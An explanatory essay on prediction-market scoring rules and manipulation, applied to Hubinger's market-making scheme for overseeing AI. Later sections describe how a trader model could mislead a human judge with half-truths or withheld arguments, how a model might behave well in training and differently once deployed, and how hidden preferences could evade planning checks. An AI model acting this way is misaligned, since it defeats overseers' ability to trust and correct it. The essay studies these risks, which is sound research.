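# Can market-based oversight of AI resist manipulation by a better-informed trader?

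## How a market pays for forecasts, and how a price can be manipulated

In a prediction market, people trade contracts that pay a fixed sum if some event happens and nothing if it does not. One contract might pay $1 if the US Federal Reserve cuts interest rates in September. A person who puts the chance of a cut at 70% expects to gain by buying that contract below 70 cents or selling it above 70 cents. These trades push the price towards what the traders believe, so people read a price of 70 cents as a probability of 70%. *Designing Markets for Prediction* (Chen and Pennock, 2010) treats the forecast as the market's purpose and trade as the means of getting it. An operator who wants the information may be willing to lose money on the market.

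For years these markets were small. Hewlett-Packard ran some internal ones, and *Combinatorial Information Market Design* (Hanson, 2003) reports that they beat the official forecasts of printer sales six times out of eight. *Settlement Manipulation in Prediction Markets* (Dai, Jia and Yu, 2026) puts the combined volume on the two largest platforms, Kalshi and Polymarket, at about $24 billion a month by April 2026. The prices carry a good deal of information but are not exact probabilities. *Different Markets, Different Regulatory Priorities* (Macey and Enriques, 2026) cites a study of more than 300,000 Kalshi contracts in which the cheap ones paid out substantially less often than their prices implied.

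Some proposals for supervising AI systems use this arrangement but replace the event with a human judge's final opinion, so they are also vulnerable to manipulation. How vulnerable they are depends on how the market pays its traders.

### Paying one forecaster

The obvious way to pay an expert for a forecast rewards exaggeration. Suppose an operator asks an expert for the probability of rain and later pays, in dollars, whatever probability the expert gave to the outcome that occurred. An expert who believes the chance of rain is 0.8 and reports r expects to receive 0.8r + 0.2(1 − r) = 0.2 + 0.6r. This increases with r, so the expert reports that rain is certain.

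A strictly proper scoring rule removes the temptation. It is a payment for forecasts under which reporting one's true belief is the only way to maximise the expected payment. Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, write the condition as S(Q, Q) ≥ S(P, Q), with equality only when P = Q. Here Q is what the forecaster believes, P is what the forecaster reports, and S(P, Q) is the payment the forecaster expects from that report. The logarithmic rule meets the condition. It pays

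b × log(r)

where r is the probability the forecaster gave to what actually happened, log is the natural logarithm, and b is a positive number that sets the size of the stakes. The rain expert now expects b × (0.8 log r + 0.2 log(1 − r)). At the maximum the slope is zero, which requires 0.8/r = 0.2/(1 − r), and the only solution is r = 0.8. (The logarithm of a probability is never positive, so an operator would add a constant to make the job worth taking. The constant has no bearing on what to report.) Other rules pass the same test, among them the quadratic rule that Brier introduced for forecasts in 1950.

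### Paying many forecasters

Two experts will usually give different estimates, and a scoring rule can't combine them. Ordinary trading can, but each bet needs someone willing to take the other side. Hanson points to the case where one person knows something about an event and everyone else is aware of knowing nothing about it. No sensible person would bet against the informed trader, so the information never reaches the market price.

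Hanson's remedy was the market scoring rule, a market in which each trader changes the current probability and receives the new forecast's score minus the old one's. The operator opens with some probability. Anyone may replace it at any time, on condition that they take over the duty of paying the previous forecaster. In the logarithmic version, the LMSR (logarithmic market scoring rule), a trader who changes the probability of what eventually happens from p_old to p_new receives

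b × log(p_new / p_old)

and pays that amount if it is negative. The trader arrives too late to alter p_old. The subtraction therefore takes the same sum off the payment whatever the trader reports, and the honest report remains the best one.

People trading in an LMSR need never see a logarithm. They can buy and sell shares that pay 1 if the answer is yes (or no), and Chen and Vaughan (2010), in *A New Understanding of Prediction Markets Via No-Regret Learning*, set out the pricing formula that makes the two versions equivalent. If traders hold q_Y yes shares and q_N no shares, the price of a yes share is

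e^(q_Y/b) / (e^(q_Y/b) + e^(q_N/b)).

With b = 1 and an opening price of 0.5, a trader who wants to raise the price to 0.8 has to buy 1.386 yes shares, which cost 0.916 in total because the price rises during the purchase. If the answer is yes, the trader's profit is 1.386 − 0.916 = 0.470, which is log(0.8/0.5). If the answer is no, the trader loses the full 0.916, which is −log(0.2/0.5).

Polymarket instead matches buyers with sellers, as a stock exchange does. The LMSR matters mostly because it is the version theorists have proved results about, and because it suits automated traders. *Information Aggregation with AI Agents* (2026), for example, uses it for a market where AI agents trade with £1,000 each.

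### What a lie costs

Suppose b is still 1, the price is still 0.5, and a trader believes the probability of yes is 0.8. The table gives the results of four moves the trader could make.

| New price | Payment if yes | Payment if no | Expected profit | Cost of the lie |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 0.470 | −0.916 | 0.193 | 0 |
| 0.85 | 0.531 | −1.204 | 0.184 | 0.009 |
| 0.95 | 0.642 | −2.303 | 0.053 | 0.140 |
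| 0.99 | 0.683 | −3.912 | −0.236 | 0.429 |

The honest move earns 0.8 × 0.470 − 0.2 × 0.916 = 0.193 in expectation. Moving to 0.95 earns only 0.053. The difference, 0.140, is the price of that lie, and it equals a standard quantity from information theory, the relative entropy (or Kullback–Leibler divergence) between the trader's belief and the trader's report:

0.8 × log(0.8/0.95) + 0.2 × log(0.2/0.05) = 0.140.

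The result scales in proportion to b. The opening price does not appear in the formula, so the lie costs the same wherever the market started. Honest profit has the same form. *Gaming Prediction Markets* (Chen, Dimitrov and colleagues, 2009) shows that a trader who moves the price to its own belief expects a profit of b times the relative entropy between that belief and the old price, which is where the 0.193 comes from.

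A small lie costs a trader almost nothing, as the second row shows, but the cost of a large one grows without limit as the report approaches certainty. The third row is more troubling because a trader who exaggerates from 0.8 to 0.95 still expects to make money. Its real information earns more than the exaggeration costs, so an operator who watched only for traders with losing records could miss it.

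The most the operator can lose is easy to calculate. Suppose a second trader follows the honest one and moves the price from 0.8 to 0.9, and the answer is yes. The two traders receive 0.470 and 0.118. Their total, 0.588, is log(0.9/0.5), because the intermediate price cancels out. *Logarithmic Market Scoring Rules for Modular Combinatorial Information Aggregation* (Hanson, 2007) shows that this always happens, so the total cost depends only on the first and last prices, however many trades occur in between. In the worst case, the market opens at 0.5 and ends with traders certain of the right answer, and the operator loses b log 2, or 0.693b.

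With b set at $1,000, the operator can lose at most $693, and dishonestly moving the price from 0.8 to 0.95 costs a trader $140. To raise that cost to $1,400, the operator must provide ten times the subsidy.

### What the guarantee assumes

The claim that honesty pays best under a market scoring rule applies only to a trader that trades once, has no outside stake in the price, and cannot affect the outcome. The trader must also be risk-neutral, meaning that it values a sure dollar exactly as much as an even chance of two dollars. With one exception, manipulation arises when a trader doesn't fit this description.

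Even when every assumption holds, a trader who believes the probability is 0.8 can still move the price to 0.95. The rules make the trader pay for this but do not prevent it. In *Price Manipulation in Prediction Markets*, Huang and Shoham study this kind of manipulator, who wants the market's probability to be as high as possible and does not care about profit or loss in the market. How long the false price lasts depends on whether anyone else has the knowledge and money to correct it by trading.

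In the theory, a trader that maximises only the reward of its current move is called "myopic", or more plainly "single-step". Hanson conceded in a footnote to the original design that the analysis ignores how one report may influence later reports and so affect the profit from trading again. A trader that can return for a second trade has two tactics available. Withholding means delaying or never revealing information to profit from it later. Bluffing means trading against one's own information to mislead later traders and then profit from their mistakes.

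Ban (2018), in *Strategy-Proof Incentives for Predictions*, gives an example of the first. Every clue about some quantity is off by the same unknown amount and is equally likely to be too high or too low. Anyone who sees one clue of each kind can average them to get the exact answer. An expert gets a private clue on Sunday, the public gets one on Monday, and the expert gets another on Tuesday. If the expert reveals Sunday's clue, there is a 50% chance that everyone knows the answer on Monday. If the expert keeps quiet, the expert has a 75% chance of being the one to announce it on Tuesday. Under the logarithmic rule, the expert does better by not telling the truth on Sunday.

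An outside stake is a gain or loss, separate from the trader's market payment, that depends on the price or on a decision based on it. Chen, Gao and colleagues (2014), in *Market manipulation with outside incentives*, imagine a public health agency that decides how much flu vaccine to buy by looking at a prediction market on the coming season. A vaccine maker who trades in that market would like the price to be high, because the agency would then order more. If the company simply earned more in bad flu seasons, whatever the price, that would not be an outside stake. Its expected extra earnings would be the same for every report it could make, so a risk-neutral company would still trade honestly. (A risk-averse one might use the market as insurance, which distorts the price in another way.) In the $1,000 market above, a company that gained more than $140 from a price of 0.95 instead of 0.8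 would benefit from lying if the agency took the price at face value, though a sensible agency might not.

The remaining assumption is that the trader can forecast the outcome but not influence it. Chakraborty and Das, in *Trading On A Rigged Game*, list people who can do both: the referee of a match, the congressional staffer close to a vote, the software engineer who can delay a product. Such a trader can place a bet and then make it come true. The final price may be accurate, which makes this kind of manipulation hard to detect in a record of forecasts. A trader can also leave the event alone and influence the resolution, the ruling on what happened, which decides who gets paid. Dai and colleagues found evidence of something close to this in Polymarket's five-minute Bitcoin contracts, where holders apparently traded Bitcoin itself in the last seconds to move the price that determined the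 payout. When the market settles on a judge's opinion, the outcome and the ruling are the same, so anyone who can persuade the judge can influence the outcome.

Lawyers classify manipulation differently. No US statute defines it, and Macey and Enriques use the categories of securities law: information-based manipulation (false statements), trade-based (trades alone) and action-based (acts that change what the contract is worth). The scheme above has no separate category for false statements because they can serve any of the purposes it lists. A rumour, for instance, shifts the price a trader will meet later, as a bluff does, but without the cost of a losing trade.

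### What "better-informed" means

Private information is evidence that only one trader has about the question. A trader is better-informed than the others if they would change their probability after seeing its private information.

In an example from Chen and colleagues, a factory has made a batch of goods from either good or poor materials. Suppose goods made from poor materials break within a month 10% of the time, and goods made from good materials 1% of the time. The market's probability of "poor materials" starts at 0.5. A customer whose purchase broke should now believe 0.1/(0.1 + 0.01), or about 0.909, and with b = 1 can expect to earn 0.389 by moving the price there. A customer whose purchase survived should believe 0.476, and can expect to earn about 0.001. Both customers have private information, but the market pays according to how far that information moves the probability, and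 the second customer's barely moves it.

The customer with the broken product is better informed but will still be wrong one time in eleven, so a trader can push the price the wrong way without manipulating it. A trade is manipulative if it goes against the trader's own evidence, which outsiders usually cannot see.

Profiting from knowing more is not in itself manipulation either. In May 2026 US authorities brought criminal and civil cases against a Google engineer who had allegedly made about $1.2 million trading on the company's search rankings before their release. The engineer may have broken a duty to Google, but trades like those move a price towards the truth. Macey and Enriques argue that such informed trading usually improves a prediction market's forecasts, which are all it produces. The same private knowledge also makes a bluff believable, because traders who know that someone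 is better informed have good reason to follow that person's trades.

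## A training scheme in which one model predicts a verdict and another moves it

Suppose a company wants to know whether a million-line program sends its users' passwords to an outside server. An AI model has read the whole program, but the company's engineer has not and never will. An ordinary prediction market is little help, because no event is sure to settle the question and determine whom the operator should pay. The engineer can give an opinion, but it will be based on a small part of the code.

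Evan Hubinger (2020), in *AI safety via market making*, proposed settling the market on that opinion anyway, after an AI model has had every chance to change it. One model, the predictor, estimates the probability that the engineer, who acts as the judge, will finally answer yes. A second model, the trader, writes arguments for the judge to read and earns more the further each argument moves the predictor's estimate.

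### How a run works

Training repeats the same run over many questions:

1. The predictor reads the question and any arguments the trader has already made, and states a probability.
2. The trader reads the same material and writes an argument meant to move that probability as far as possible, in either direction.
3. The argument joins the transcript, and the run returns to step 1.
4. Once the prediction stops moving, or after a set number of rounds, the judge reads the transcript and gives a verdict. The verdict is itself a probability.

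Each model then receives a loss for each round, which is a score that training pushes down. Call the prediction in round t p_t and the verdict p*. With the logarithmic rule, the predictor's loss is

−p* log(p_t) − (1 − p*) log(1 − p_t)

and it is smallest when p_t equals p*. The trader's loss is the size of the swing it causes, with a minus sign:

−|p_(t+1) − p_t|

No prediction follows the last argument, so the operator either measures that swing against the verdict or runs the predictor once more.

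The table follows an invented run on the password question, with the verdict standing in for the missing fifth prediction.

| Round | Prediction | Trader's argument | Next prediction | Predictor's loss | Trader's loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.30 | The login code calls a function that posts the password to an outside address | 0.80 | 1.119 | −0.50 |
| 2 | 0.80 | That function runs only in test versions | 0.25 | 0.362 | −0.55 |
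| 3 | 0.25 | The build record shows that the version now on sale is a test version | 0.85 | 1.276 | −0.60 |
| 4 | 0.85 | The outside address belongs to an advertising firm | 0.90 (verdict) | 0.336 | −0.05 |

In round 2, the trader rebuts its own argument from round 1, because a prediction of 0.80 can move further down than up.

The predictor's target in every round is the final verdict, not the opinion the judge would hold after reading that far. The prediction of 0.25 in round 3 therefore does very badly, even though it may describe quite well what the judge would have thought at that point. The lowest possible loss against a verdict of 0.90 is 0.325. Predicting 0.90 in all four rounds would have given the predictor that loss each time, and the trader would have earned nothing.

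Training is supposed to teach the predictor what the trader is likely to argue and how the judge is likely to respond, until no argument moves the judge's verdict away from the prediction. The operator then discards the trader and deploys only the predictor, which takes a question and returns a probability. Hubinger doubts that the trader would be much use by then, since its objective changes every time the predictor learns to anticipate its arguments.

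The same mechanism is supposed to deal with misleading arguments. Suppose the version on sale had been a normal one, with no more facts to reveal after round 2. The round 1 argument, which earned the trader 0.50, would then have been a half-truth. A predictor that expected the rebuttal would have stayed near 0.25 throughout, and the argument would have earned nothing. But the predictor has to know about the rebuttal or guess that one is coming. If only the trader knows which functions run in which versions, the predictor may be unable to tell a half-truth from a real discovery.

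### The market behind the scheme

Hubinger got the idea from a thought experiment about an ordinary market. A contract on some event trades at price p. A trader has k dollars, too little to move the price, but can change the chance of the event from p to q.

If q is higher than p, the trader should buy yes shares first and act afterwards. Spending k dollars buys k/p shares, each worth q on average, so the expected profit is k(q − p)/p. If q is lower, the trader should buy no shares instead, which cost 1 − p each, and the expected profit is k(p − q)/(1 − p). With $100 and a price of 0.60, an action that raises the chance to 0.90 earns $50 on average, and one that lowers it to 0.30 earns $75. A bigger change in either direction earns more, so the trader has an incentive to move the probability as far as possible from the price, whether that makes the event more or less likely.

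Suppose many people can bet on an event and then act to change its probability, but the price stays still. Hubinger concludes that the price is roughly the probability the event would have after people had taken all the actions open to them, even if nobody has taken any yet. Otherwise, someone could buy, act and make money. The training scheme replaces the event with the judge's opinion and the actions with arguments. A stable price then estimates what the judge would think after hearing every argument on either side, which Hubinger calls a sort of reflective equilibrium.

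In an ordinary prediction market, this trader would be cheating, much like the referee Chakraborty and Das describe, who bets on a match and then decides the outcome. The scheme trains a model to act like this referee and relies on the predictor to foresee the result.

### What a stable prediction would show

When the prediction stops moving, this trader has found no further argument that this predictor expects to change the verdict. Concluding that no argument would change the judge's mind requires assuming that the predictor is accurate and that the trader is trying to find such an argument and could find one if it existed.

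The predictor's loss helps keep its predictions accurate. A predictor that ignored all arguments would be stable, but the judge reads the arguments, so the predictor's loss would rise when the verdict differed from its prediction. The trader has no comparable check. The prediction stops moving whether the trader has run out of good arguments, is too weak to find them, or is withholding them.

One of the first comments on Hubinger's post pointed out that a judge can stop changing their mind without reaching the correct answer. Hubinger agreed that some false arguments might convince people more than any true ones, even after they had heard all the counterarguments. Another reader imagined an opening argument that moves the judge a long way and persuades them to read no further. Every later prediction would then match the verdict exactly, so the run would look like a success.

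The prediction might also never settle. This happens if the trader can always say something to shift the judge off their current answer, even when that answer is true. Suppose the judge always sides with the last argument, so that runs end at 0.90 or 0.20 equally often. The best opening prediction is then the average, 0.55. Someone who saw 0.55 from the deployed predictor could not tell whether the judge would end up undecided or confident in whatever they had heard last.

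The scheme needs a rule for when predictions have "stopped moving". Gho, Muppavarapu and colleagues (2025), in *From Competition to Coordination*, end a simplified version of the run when the last three predictions lie within 0.2 of each other, or after ten predictions. A sequence of 0.45, 0.54 and 0.63 would count as stopped, although it has crossed from no to yes and is still rising. A stricter threshold would help, but it would need more rounds.

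Some questions would take the judge longer to settle than any question used in training. A commenter on Hubinger's post compared this to asking an educated person in 1690 whether liberal democracy is a good idea. If every training run lasts ten rounds, the predictor learns to forecast the judge's opinion after ten rounds, which on such a question might reflect little more than the judge's prejudices. Hubinger would stop each run at convergence instead of after a fixed number of rounds. But he conceded that he could not say what the predictor would do with a longer question, because that depends on how neural networks generalise.

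### Paying a liar to change your mind

While working on the scheme, Hubinger found that it closely resembled an older idea. In *How to buy a truth from a liar*, Katja Grace considers an employer who wants the answer to a yes-or-no question from employees who know the evidence but have no reason to be honest. The employer can't pay extra for the truth without already knowing it. Grace proposes paying the employees every time the employer's mind changes within a fixed period.

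Suppose the employer starts at no, but the evidence as a whole supports yes. An employee might show some of it to move the employer to yes, then show a misleading piece to move them back to no, earning two payments. But the rest of the evidence would change the employer's mind once more and earn a third payment, so an employee who cares only about money will not stop at two. The employer therefore always ends on the side that all the evidence supports, though perhaps without having seen all of it.

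Grace thinks this needs only some chance that the employer would change their mind on seeing everything. But it gives the employer a reason to cheat by privately accepting the evidence and refusing to admit it. Grace would have the employer commit in advance to act on their stated belief when the period ends, or to bet on it, so that they stand to lose by pretending. Hubinger's judge pays nobody, so it doesn't have this incentive.

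Real beliefs come in degrees, which is a problem for the idea. Paul Christiano, another AI safety researcher, eventually gave up on it because a dishonest trader that plans ahead would split the information into tiny pieces to collect more payments. Hubinger responds by requiring a trader that doesn't plan ahead.

### Answers longer than yes or no

A tool that returns only the probability of a yes is of limited use, particularly if it gives no reasons and is sometimes wrong. Hubinger extends the scheme by having the predictor give a probability to every answer the judge might write, which language models can already do, one word at a time. If the judge writes "the sample is too small" and the predictor had given that answer a probability of 0.3, the logarithmic loss is −log 0.3, or 1.204. At 0.7 it is 0.357. The trader gets a higher reward when its argument makes the predictor's earlier prediction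 a worse forecast of its later one. After training, the operator can have the predictor write the sort of answer the judge would have reached.

*Extrapolating Volition with Recursive Information Markets* (Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh, 2026) extends the scheme to any decision a judge has to make and changes what earns a reward. It starts from an example in which an event has a probability of 0.1. One fact raises the probability to 0.4, and a second, which puts the first in context, lowers it to 0.2. A seller who knows both facts and is paid according to how valuable the message looks to the judge at the time will reveal only the first. Hubinger's trader would have the same incentive if the predictor took each argument at face value, because the first fact alone moves the probability by 0.30, while both together move it by only 0.10.

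In the alternative scheme, copies of one model take turns sending messages. The operator records what the judge would decide after each message but assigns rewards only at the end. The reward for each message is how much it improved the judge's decision, as assessed by the judge after reading all the messages, minus the cost of producing it. When the decision is a probability and the score is logarithmic, this amounts to a market scoring rule settled by the judge's final opinion.

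| Message | Judge's probability | Reward for size of swing | Reward judged at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| First fact alone | 0.1 to 0.4 | 0.30 | −0.047 |
| Second fact, sent afterwards | 0.4 to 0.2 | 0.20 | 0.092 |
| Both facts at once | 0.1 to 0.2 | 0.10 | 0.044 |

Telling the half-truth loses money when it is judged at the end, provided that another copy supplies the missing fact. That copy has an incentive to do so because the correction earns 0.092.

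Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh prove that in equilibrium the first copy sends a message that no later copy can profitably add to, and the others stay silent. Among such messages, the first copy picks the one that looks most valuable to the judge, which is not always the one the judge most needs. In another of their examples, a low-cost message points to the right decision and a second low-cost message refutes it. A third message would refute the refutation, but it costs 100, and the right decision is worth only 1 more than the wrong one. The first copy therefore never makes the correct argument, and the judge stays with the wrong decision. They hope to show that the judge can never lose more than it would cost to defend the correct information, but they have not yet proved it.

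### How the scheme differs from debate

Hubinger's scheme builds on AI safety via debate, in which two models argue for opposing answers and a human judge picks the winner. When a question has many possible answers, the judge of a debate hears only the two most convincing, whereas the trader in Hubinger's scheme can bring up any answer that would move the prediction. Hubinger therefore expects his scheme to bring the judge's final opinion closer to what they would think after hearing everything, though he says he does not hold this view very strongly.

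On the other hand, the judge has a harder job than in a debate, because they must reach the right conclusion from the transcript rather than just decide which of two arguments is better. A commenter on the post gave the example of adding up a long list of numbers when the judge can only check the sum of two numbers at a time.

In a debate over the sum of 1,024 numbers, one model states the total and the subtotal for each half. If the total is wrong and the two subtotals add up to it, at least one subtotal must be wrong, and the opponent can say which. The models then debate that half in the same way, and after ten halvings they disagree about a single number, which the judge can check. At each step, the judge has some reason to accept the other half's subtotal because the opponent didn't challenge it. A lone trader has no opponent, so the judge has no reason to believe any subtotal, and the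 transcript has to include about a thousand additions.

Hubinger replied that the trader could quote the predictor's own answers to the smaller sums, though the judge would then have to trust those answers. In *Weak HCH accesses EXP*, Hubinger ranks oversight schemes by the hardest class of problems each could solve in an ideal form. Debate reaches PSPACE, the problems a computer can solve with a modest amount of memory and unlimited time. Market making reaches EXP, which allows exponentially growing time and is at least as large as PSPACE. Debate with cross-examination reaches a class at least as large as EXP. The ranking assumes models that are perfect at their training objectives, so it is weak evidence about models anyone could train.

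Debate also gives training a clearer target than market making does. One debater's gain is the other's loss, so debate has an equilibrium that training can aim for. A critic of market making observed that it is not really a game. Each of the trader's arguments changes the situation the trader will face in the next round, but the scheme requires the trader to ignore this.

### Why both models must be single-step

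Hubinger sees that restriction as the scheme's main advantage. A debater has to plan across a whole debate, and the worry is that it will also plan beyond the debate. For example, it could behave well in training in order to be deployed, then behave differently afterwards. An overseer would have to check that the debater's planning stops when the debate ends. A single-step model should do no planning across rounds, and Hubinger thinks it is easier to detect whether such planning exists than to measure how far it reaches.

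He uses "single-step" in a strict sense. The trader must choose the argument that earns the most in the current round against the current predictor, and must ignore how its own habits have shaped the predictor during training. One critic's example about counting coin tosses depends on this second requirement.

The predictor must also be single-step, even though it only forecasts. The trader chooses its arguments in response to the predictions, so a prediction can influence the verdict it is about. The lowest loss the predictor can achieve also depends on the verdict. It is 0.693 if the judge ends at 0.50, 0.325 at 0.90, and 0.056 at 0.99. A predictor that planned ahead could therefore reduce its loss by steering the judge towards certainty, and its loss would be just as low if the judge were certain of something false.

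Scoring each round separately gives neither model an incentive to plan ahead, but it doesn't guarantee that a trained model won't. Hubinger would therefore ask the predictor questions about both models and add a penalty to a model's loss based on the answers. The predictor would then be judging itself as well as the trader, and it would have to be fairly good at such questions already for its answers to be useful. Holmes's early *Demonstration of AI Safety via Market Making* doesn't test this idea, because it had open language models play both parts but had not yet implemented the training.

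### Which assumptions of the honesty guarantee survive

Hubinger's two models meet the conditions for honest trading under a market scoring rule to very different degrees.

| Condition | Predictor | Trader |
|---|---|---|
| Strictly proper score | Kept, with the verdict as the outcome | Dropped: it earns by moving the prediction either way |
| Trades only once | Replaced by the single-step requirement | Replaced by the single-step requirement |
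| Cannot affect the outcome | Weakened, because the trader responds to its predictions | Dropped on purpose |
| No outside stake | Assumed | Assumed |
| Risk-neutral | Kept, if training minimises the average loss | Kept, if training minimises the average loss |

The predictor therefore has good reason to be honest about what the judge will think, but the trader has no comparable reason to be honest. A trader who lies in an LMSR loses expected profit, whereas Hubinger's trader stakes nothing and its reward for a round can't fall below zero. It gives up reward by making a false argument only if another argument would have caused a larger swing, and then it gives up only the difference.

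The scheme also has no way to enforce the condition on outside stakes. Training rewards the trader only for the swing, but the trained model may still have picked up a preference for one answer. It could then choose a slightly weaker argument that pushes the judge toward that answer. Because this would happen within a single round, a check for multi-step planning would not detect it.

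## The case that manipulators pay for their own correction

Robin Hanson, the economist behind the market scoring rule, argues that a trader who wants a particular answer can make a market's price more accurate. In his Overcoming Bias blog post *Rah Price Manipulators*, he responds to a writer who feared that coal and oil companies would gladly lose money in a market on climate change if a false price delayed clean-energy laws. Hanson replies that these companies would be good for the market. Their trades carry no information about the climate, so traders who have such information can expect to win money from them, which gives people a reason to study the question.

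In the $1,000 LMSR market, moving the price from an honest 0.80 to 0.95 costs a manipulator $140. A second trader who also knows that 0.80 is right expects to earn the same $140 by moving it back. That would cover $100 of research but not $200, and a trader who only suspected a lie would want even better odds.

Hanson and Oprea turned the argument into a model in *A Manipulator Can Aid Prediction Market Accuracy* (2009). They claim that a manipulator can improve average accuracy. The title of their 2004 draft, *Manipulators Increase Information Market Accuracy*, stated the claim without the qualifier "can".

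### How the price forms without a manipulator

The model adapts the one in Kyle's *Continuous Auctions and Insider Trading* (1985). In Kyle's market, an insider knows what a contract will pay, and noise traders buy or sell at random. Market makers take the other side of every order and compete until they make no profit on average. They see only the total order, so they cannot tell the insider's trades from the noise. They set the price at their best estimate of the contract's value given that total.

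Let the value v follow a bell curve with mean p0 and standard deviation σ_v, and let the noise traders' total order u have mean zero and standard deviation σ_u. The insider's order x and the price are then

x = (σ_u/σ_v)(v − p0)

price = p0 + λ(x + u), with λ = σ_v/(2σ_u).

Here λ is how far one extra contract moves the price. If the noise doubles, λ halves and the insider trades twice as much. Smith explains in *Disclosure and Financial Markets Lecture 3* that the two changes cancel exactly, so the price removes half the variance in v however much noise there is. But the insider's expected profit, σ_vσ_u/2, doubles.

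With a single insider, extra noise makes information more valuable but doesn't change how accurate the price is. Accuracy improves only if the extra profit leads more people to become informed or informed people to do more research. The lecture notes *Kyle (1985) and Admati and Pfleiderer (1988)* extend the equations to several informed traders. If n of them know v exactly, each expects to earn σ_v s/((n + 1)√n), where s is the standard deviation of all the uninformed trading, and the variance of v left after trading is σ_v²/(n + 1). More noise therefore raises each informed trader's expected profit, and more informed traders reduce the remaining variance.

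### Adding a manipulator

Hanson and Oprea add a trader who has a target price and suffers a loss proportional to the square of the gap between the price and that target. The other traders know how much the manipulator cares but are unsure what its target is. A simplified reconstruction, which puts such a trader into Kyle's single auction, is enough to show the mechanism. (Hanson and Oprea's own version also lets traders choose how much effort to spend on information, and allows for some irrationality.)

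Suppose the manipulator knows nothing about v. It chooses its order m to maximise its expected trading profit minus k(price − T)², where T is its target and k measures how much it cares. The others believe that T has mean t and standard deviation σ_T. The manipulator's best order is

m = 2k(t − p0) + k(T − t)/(1 + kλ).

Everyone expects the first part, so market makers subtract it from the total order before they set the price, and a known bias has no effect. The manipulator still has to place this part, because market makers would read a shortfall as bad news and lower the price. Only the second part moves the price. It depends on how far the manipulator's true target differs from the expected one, which nobody else can predict, so it acts like extra noise.

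For example, a vaccine maker may want a public health agency to expect a bad flu season. A contract pays $1 for each flu admission per 100,000 people. Traders expect 50 admissions, with a standard deviation of 10, and the noise traders' orders have a standard deviation of 120 contracts. Anyone can learn the true figure by spending $180 on research. If the company doesn't trade, two people buy the research, and each expects to earn $283 before paying for it. A third would cut each person's expected earnings to $173, which is less than the research costs.

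Now the company starts trading. The other traders think its target price is about $60, with a standard deviation of $16. Since k is 12.5, a price $10 off target is as bad for the company as losing $1,250.

| Situation | Informed traders | Expected profit each, before research costs | Typical error of the price |
|---|---|---|---|
| No manipulator | 2 | $283 | 5.8 |
| Manipulator arrives, nobody else joins | 2 | $459 | 5.8 |
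| Others respond to the higher profit | 4 | $200 | 4.5 |

The four informed traders expect to take $800 between them. On average, $512 of it comes from the company and $288 from the noise traders, so the manipulator pays for most of the research that makes the price more accurate.

The company can still succeed in a particular case. If its target is $76, it buys 410 contracts and raises the price by $3.20 on average. If its target is $44, it buys only 90, and the price falls by $3.20 because the market had expected it to buy 250. Hanson's claim is about the average over all the targets the company might have, and it holds only if the market expects a manipulator. If nobody expected one, and the two original researchers were the only informed traders, an order for 250 contracts would raise the price by about $9.80.

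### Does the price improve, or just hold steady?

A rival model supports only the weaker conclusion. Yan and Van Roy (2008), in *Reputation Markets*, study a market that rates online content, where a manipulator gains from a high or low rating and the other users don't know which. Users dislike risk and can pay a cost c to observe the content's quality, though not perfectly. In equilibrium,

error of someone who sees only the price = e^(ac) × error of someone who paid for the information,

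where a measures how much users dislike risk. If ac is 0.1, the first error is about 10.5% larger. Uncertainty about the manipulator's aim doesn't appear in the formula. More of it brings in just enough informed users to offset the confusion it causes, and accuracy stays where it was.

Yan and Van Roy do agree with Hanson that the manipulator loses money on its trades, on average, but only once the correlation between the price and the quality that users can observe exceeds about 0.71. They also find that the market needs some noise. If users knew exactly what the manipulator wanted, the price would reveal everything the informed users had learned, and nobody would pay to learn it.

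Misguided bettors subsidise real markets. Bartlett and O'Hara (2026), in *Adverse Selection in Prediction Markets*, analysed 41.6 million trades on Kalshi and found that people bet too much on yes in markets that mostly settle no. Their losses help cover what market makers lose to better-informed traders. But these bettors weren't trying to manipulate anything, and a subsidy for market makers doesn't show that anyone does more research. Hanson says that laboratory and field evidence supports his prediction about manipulators, but other experiments have contradicted it.

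### What the argument needs

Hanson and Oprea state their assumptions openly: traders have no budget limits, trading costs nothing, and there is a single rational manipulator whose desire to manipulate the market is of a strength everyone knows. An exasperated reader of Overcoming Bias quoted this list back at Hanson. Hanson accepts that the theory guarantees nothing, but thinks it creates a reasonable presumption that manipulators are not a disaster. How far that presumption applies to other markets depends on a few conditions.

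To correct a manipulated price, other traders must be able to get the relevant information. In the flu market, anyone could buy it for $180. Hahn and Tetlock (2006), in *Information Markets*, warn that prices may not be useful when only one or two people hold the relevant information. Traders who know little may also mistake a manipulated price for new information. *How manipulable are prediction markets?* (2025) models prices after a manipulative trade and predicts that later trades reverse only part of the price change. Markets should be harder to manipulate when they have more traders and those traders have less to learn from the price.

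Traders who correct the price also need capital and a willingness to risk it. In the LMSR example, the corrector loses $172 if the answer is yes, which is the more likely result. If the manipulator pushes the price up ten more times, the corrector has to risk another $1,720 to keep undoing it. Kyle notes that even the finding that noise does no harm would not hold if the insider were risk-averse.

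Finally, correctors must expect to be paid for being right, which requires that nobody can control how the market resolves. Dai and colleagues model a manipulator who trades in a market whose closing price settles a separate contract, as with Polymarket's Bitcoin contracts. In their model, uninformed trading always makes the closing price less informative. Sometimes the manipulator replaces an informed trader as the only trader in the final window. At other times, the manipulator's purchases are indistinguishable from informed ones, so a purchase reveals less. The manipulator adds noise, as in Hanson's account, but the model doesn't allow additional informed traders to enter and profit from it.

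### When the manipulator knows the most

The vaccine maker in the example had a motive but no information. A real vaccine maker might know more about the coming flu season than anyone else. Another reader of Hanson's post asked how an insider with better data could prove that it wasn't a manipulator. In this kind of model it can't, and market makers let any unexpected order move the price part of the way, whoever placed it.

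Suppose the company is the only trader who can learn the true figure. An insider with no target would remove half the variance, leaving a typical error of 7.1. With the target and the same k as before, the share it removes is

1/(2(1 + kλ)),

which is always less than half. In the flu market it comes to about 38%, and the typical error rises to 7.9. The price is still better than the market's opening estimate, whose typical error was 10, because the company's knowledge affects its trades along with its motive. But the motive now makes the price worse, and no amount of profit will attract a corrector if nobody else can find out the truth.

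A well-informed manipulator isn't necessarily harmful. Yan and Van Roy's manipulator always observes the content's quality, and accuracy holds up because other users can buy the same observation. Hanson's argument fails when the manipulator has information that others can't get at a price worth paying. An AI model that has read a million-line program has such information if its only overseer is an engineer who will never read the program. If another model could also read the program, and somebody paid it to find mistakes, the argument could apply.

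### When the other side is a predictor or a copy

Hubinger's scheme has few of the participants Hanson relies on. The trader stakes nothing, so no one else can profit at its expense when it makes a misleading argument. The predictor sees only the question and the transcript, so it can't investigate a suspicious argument.

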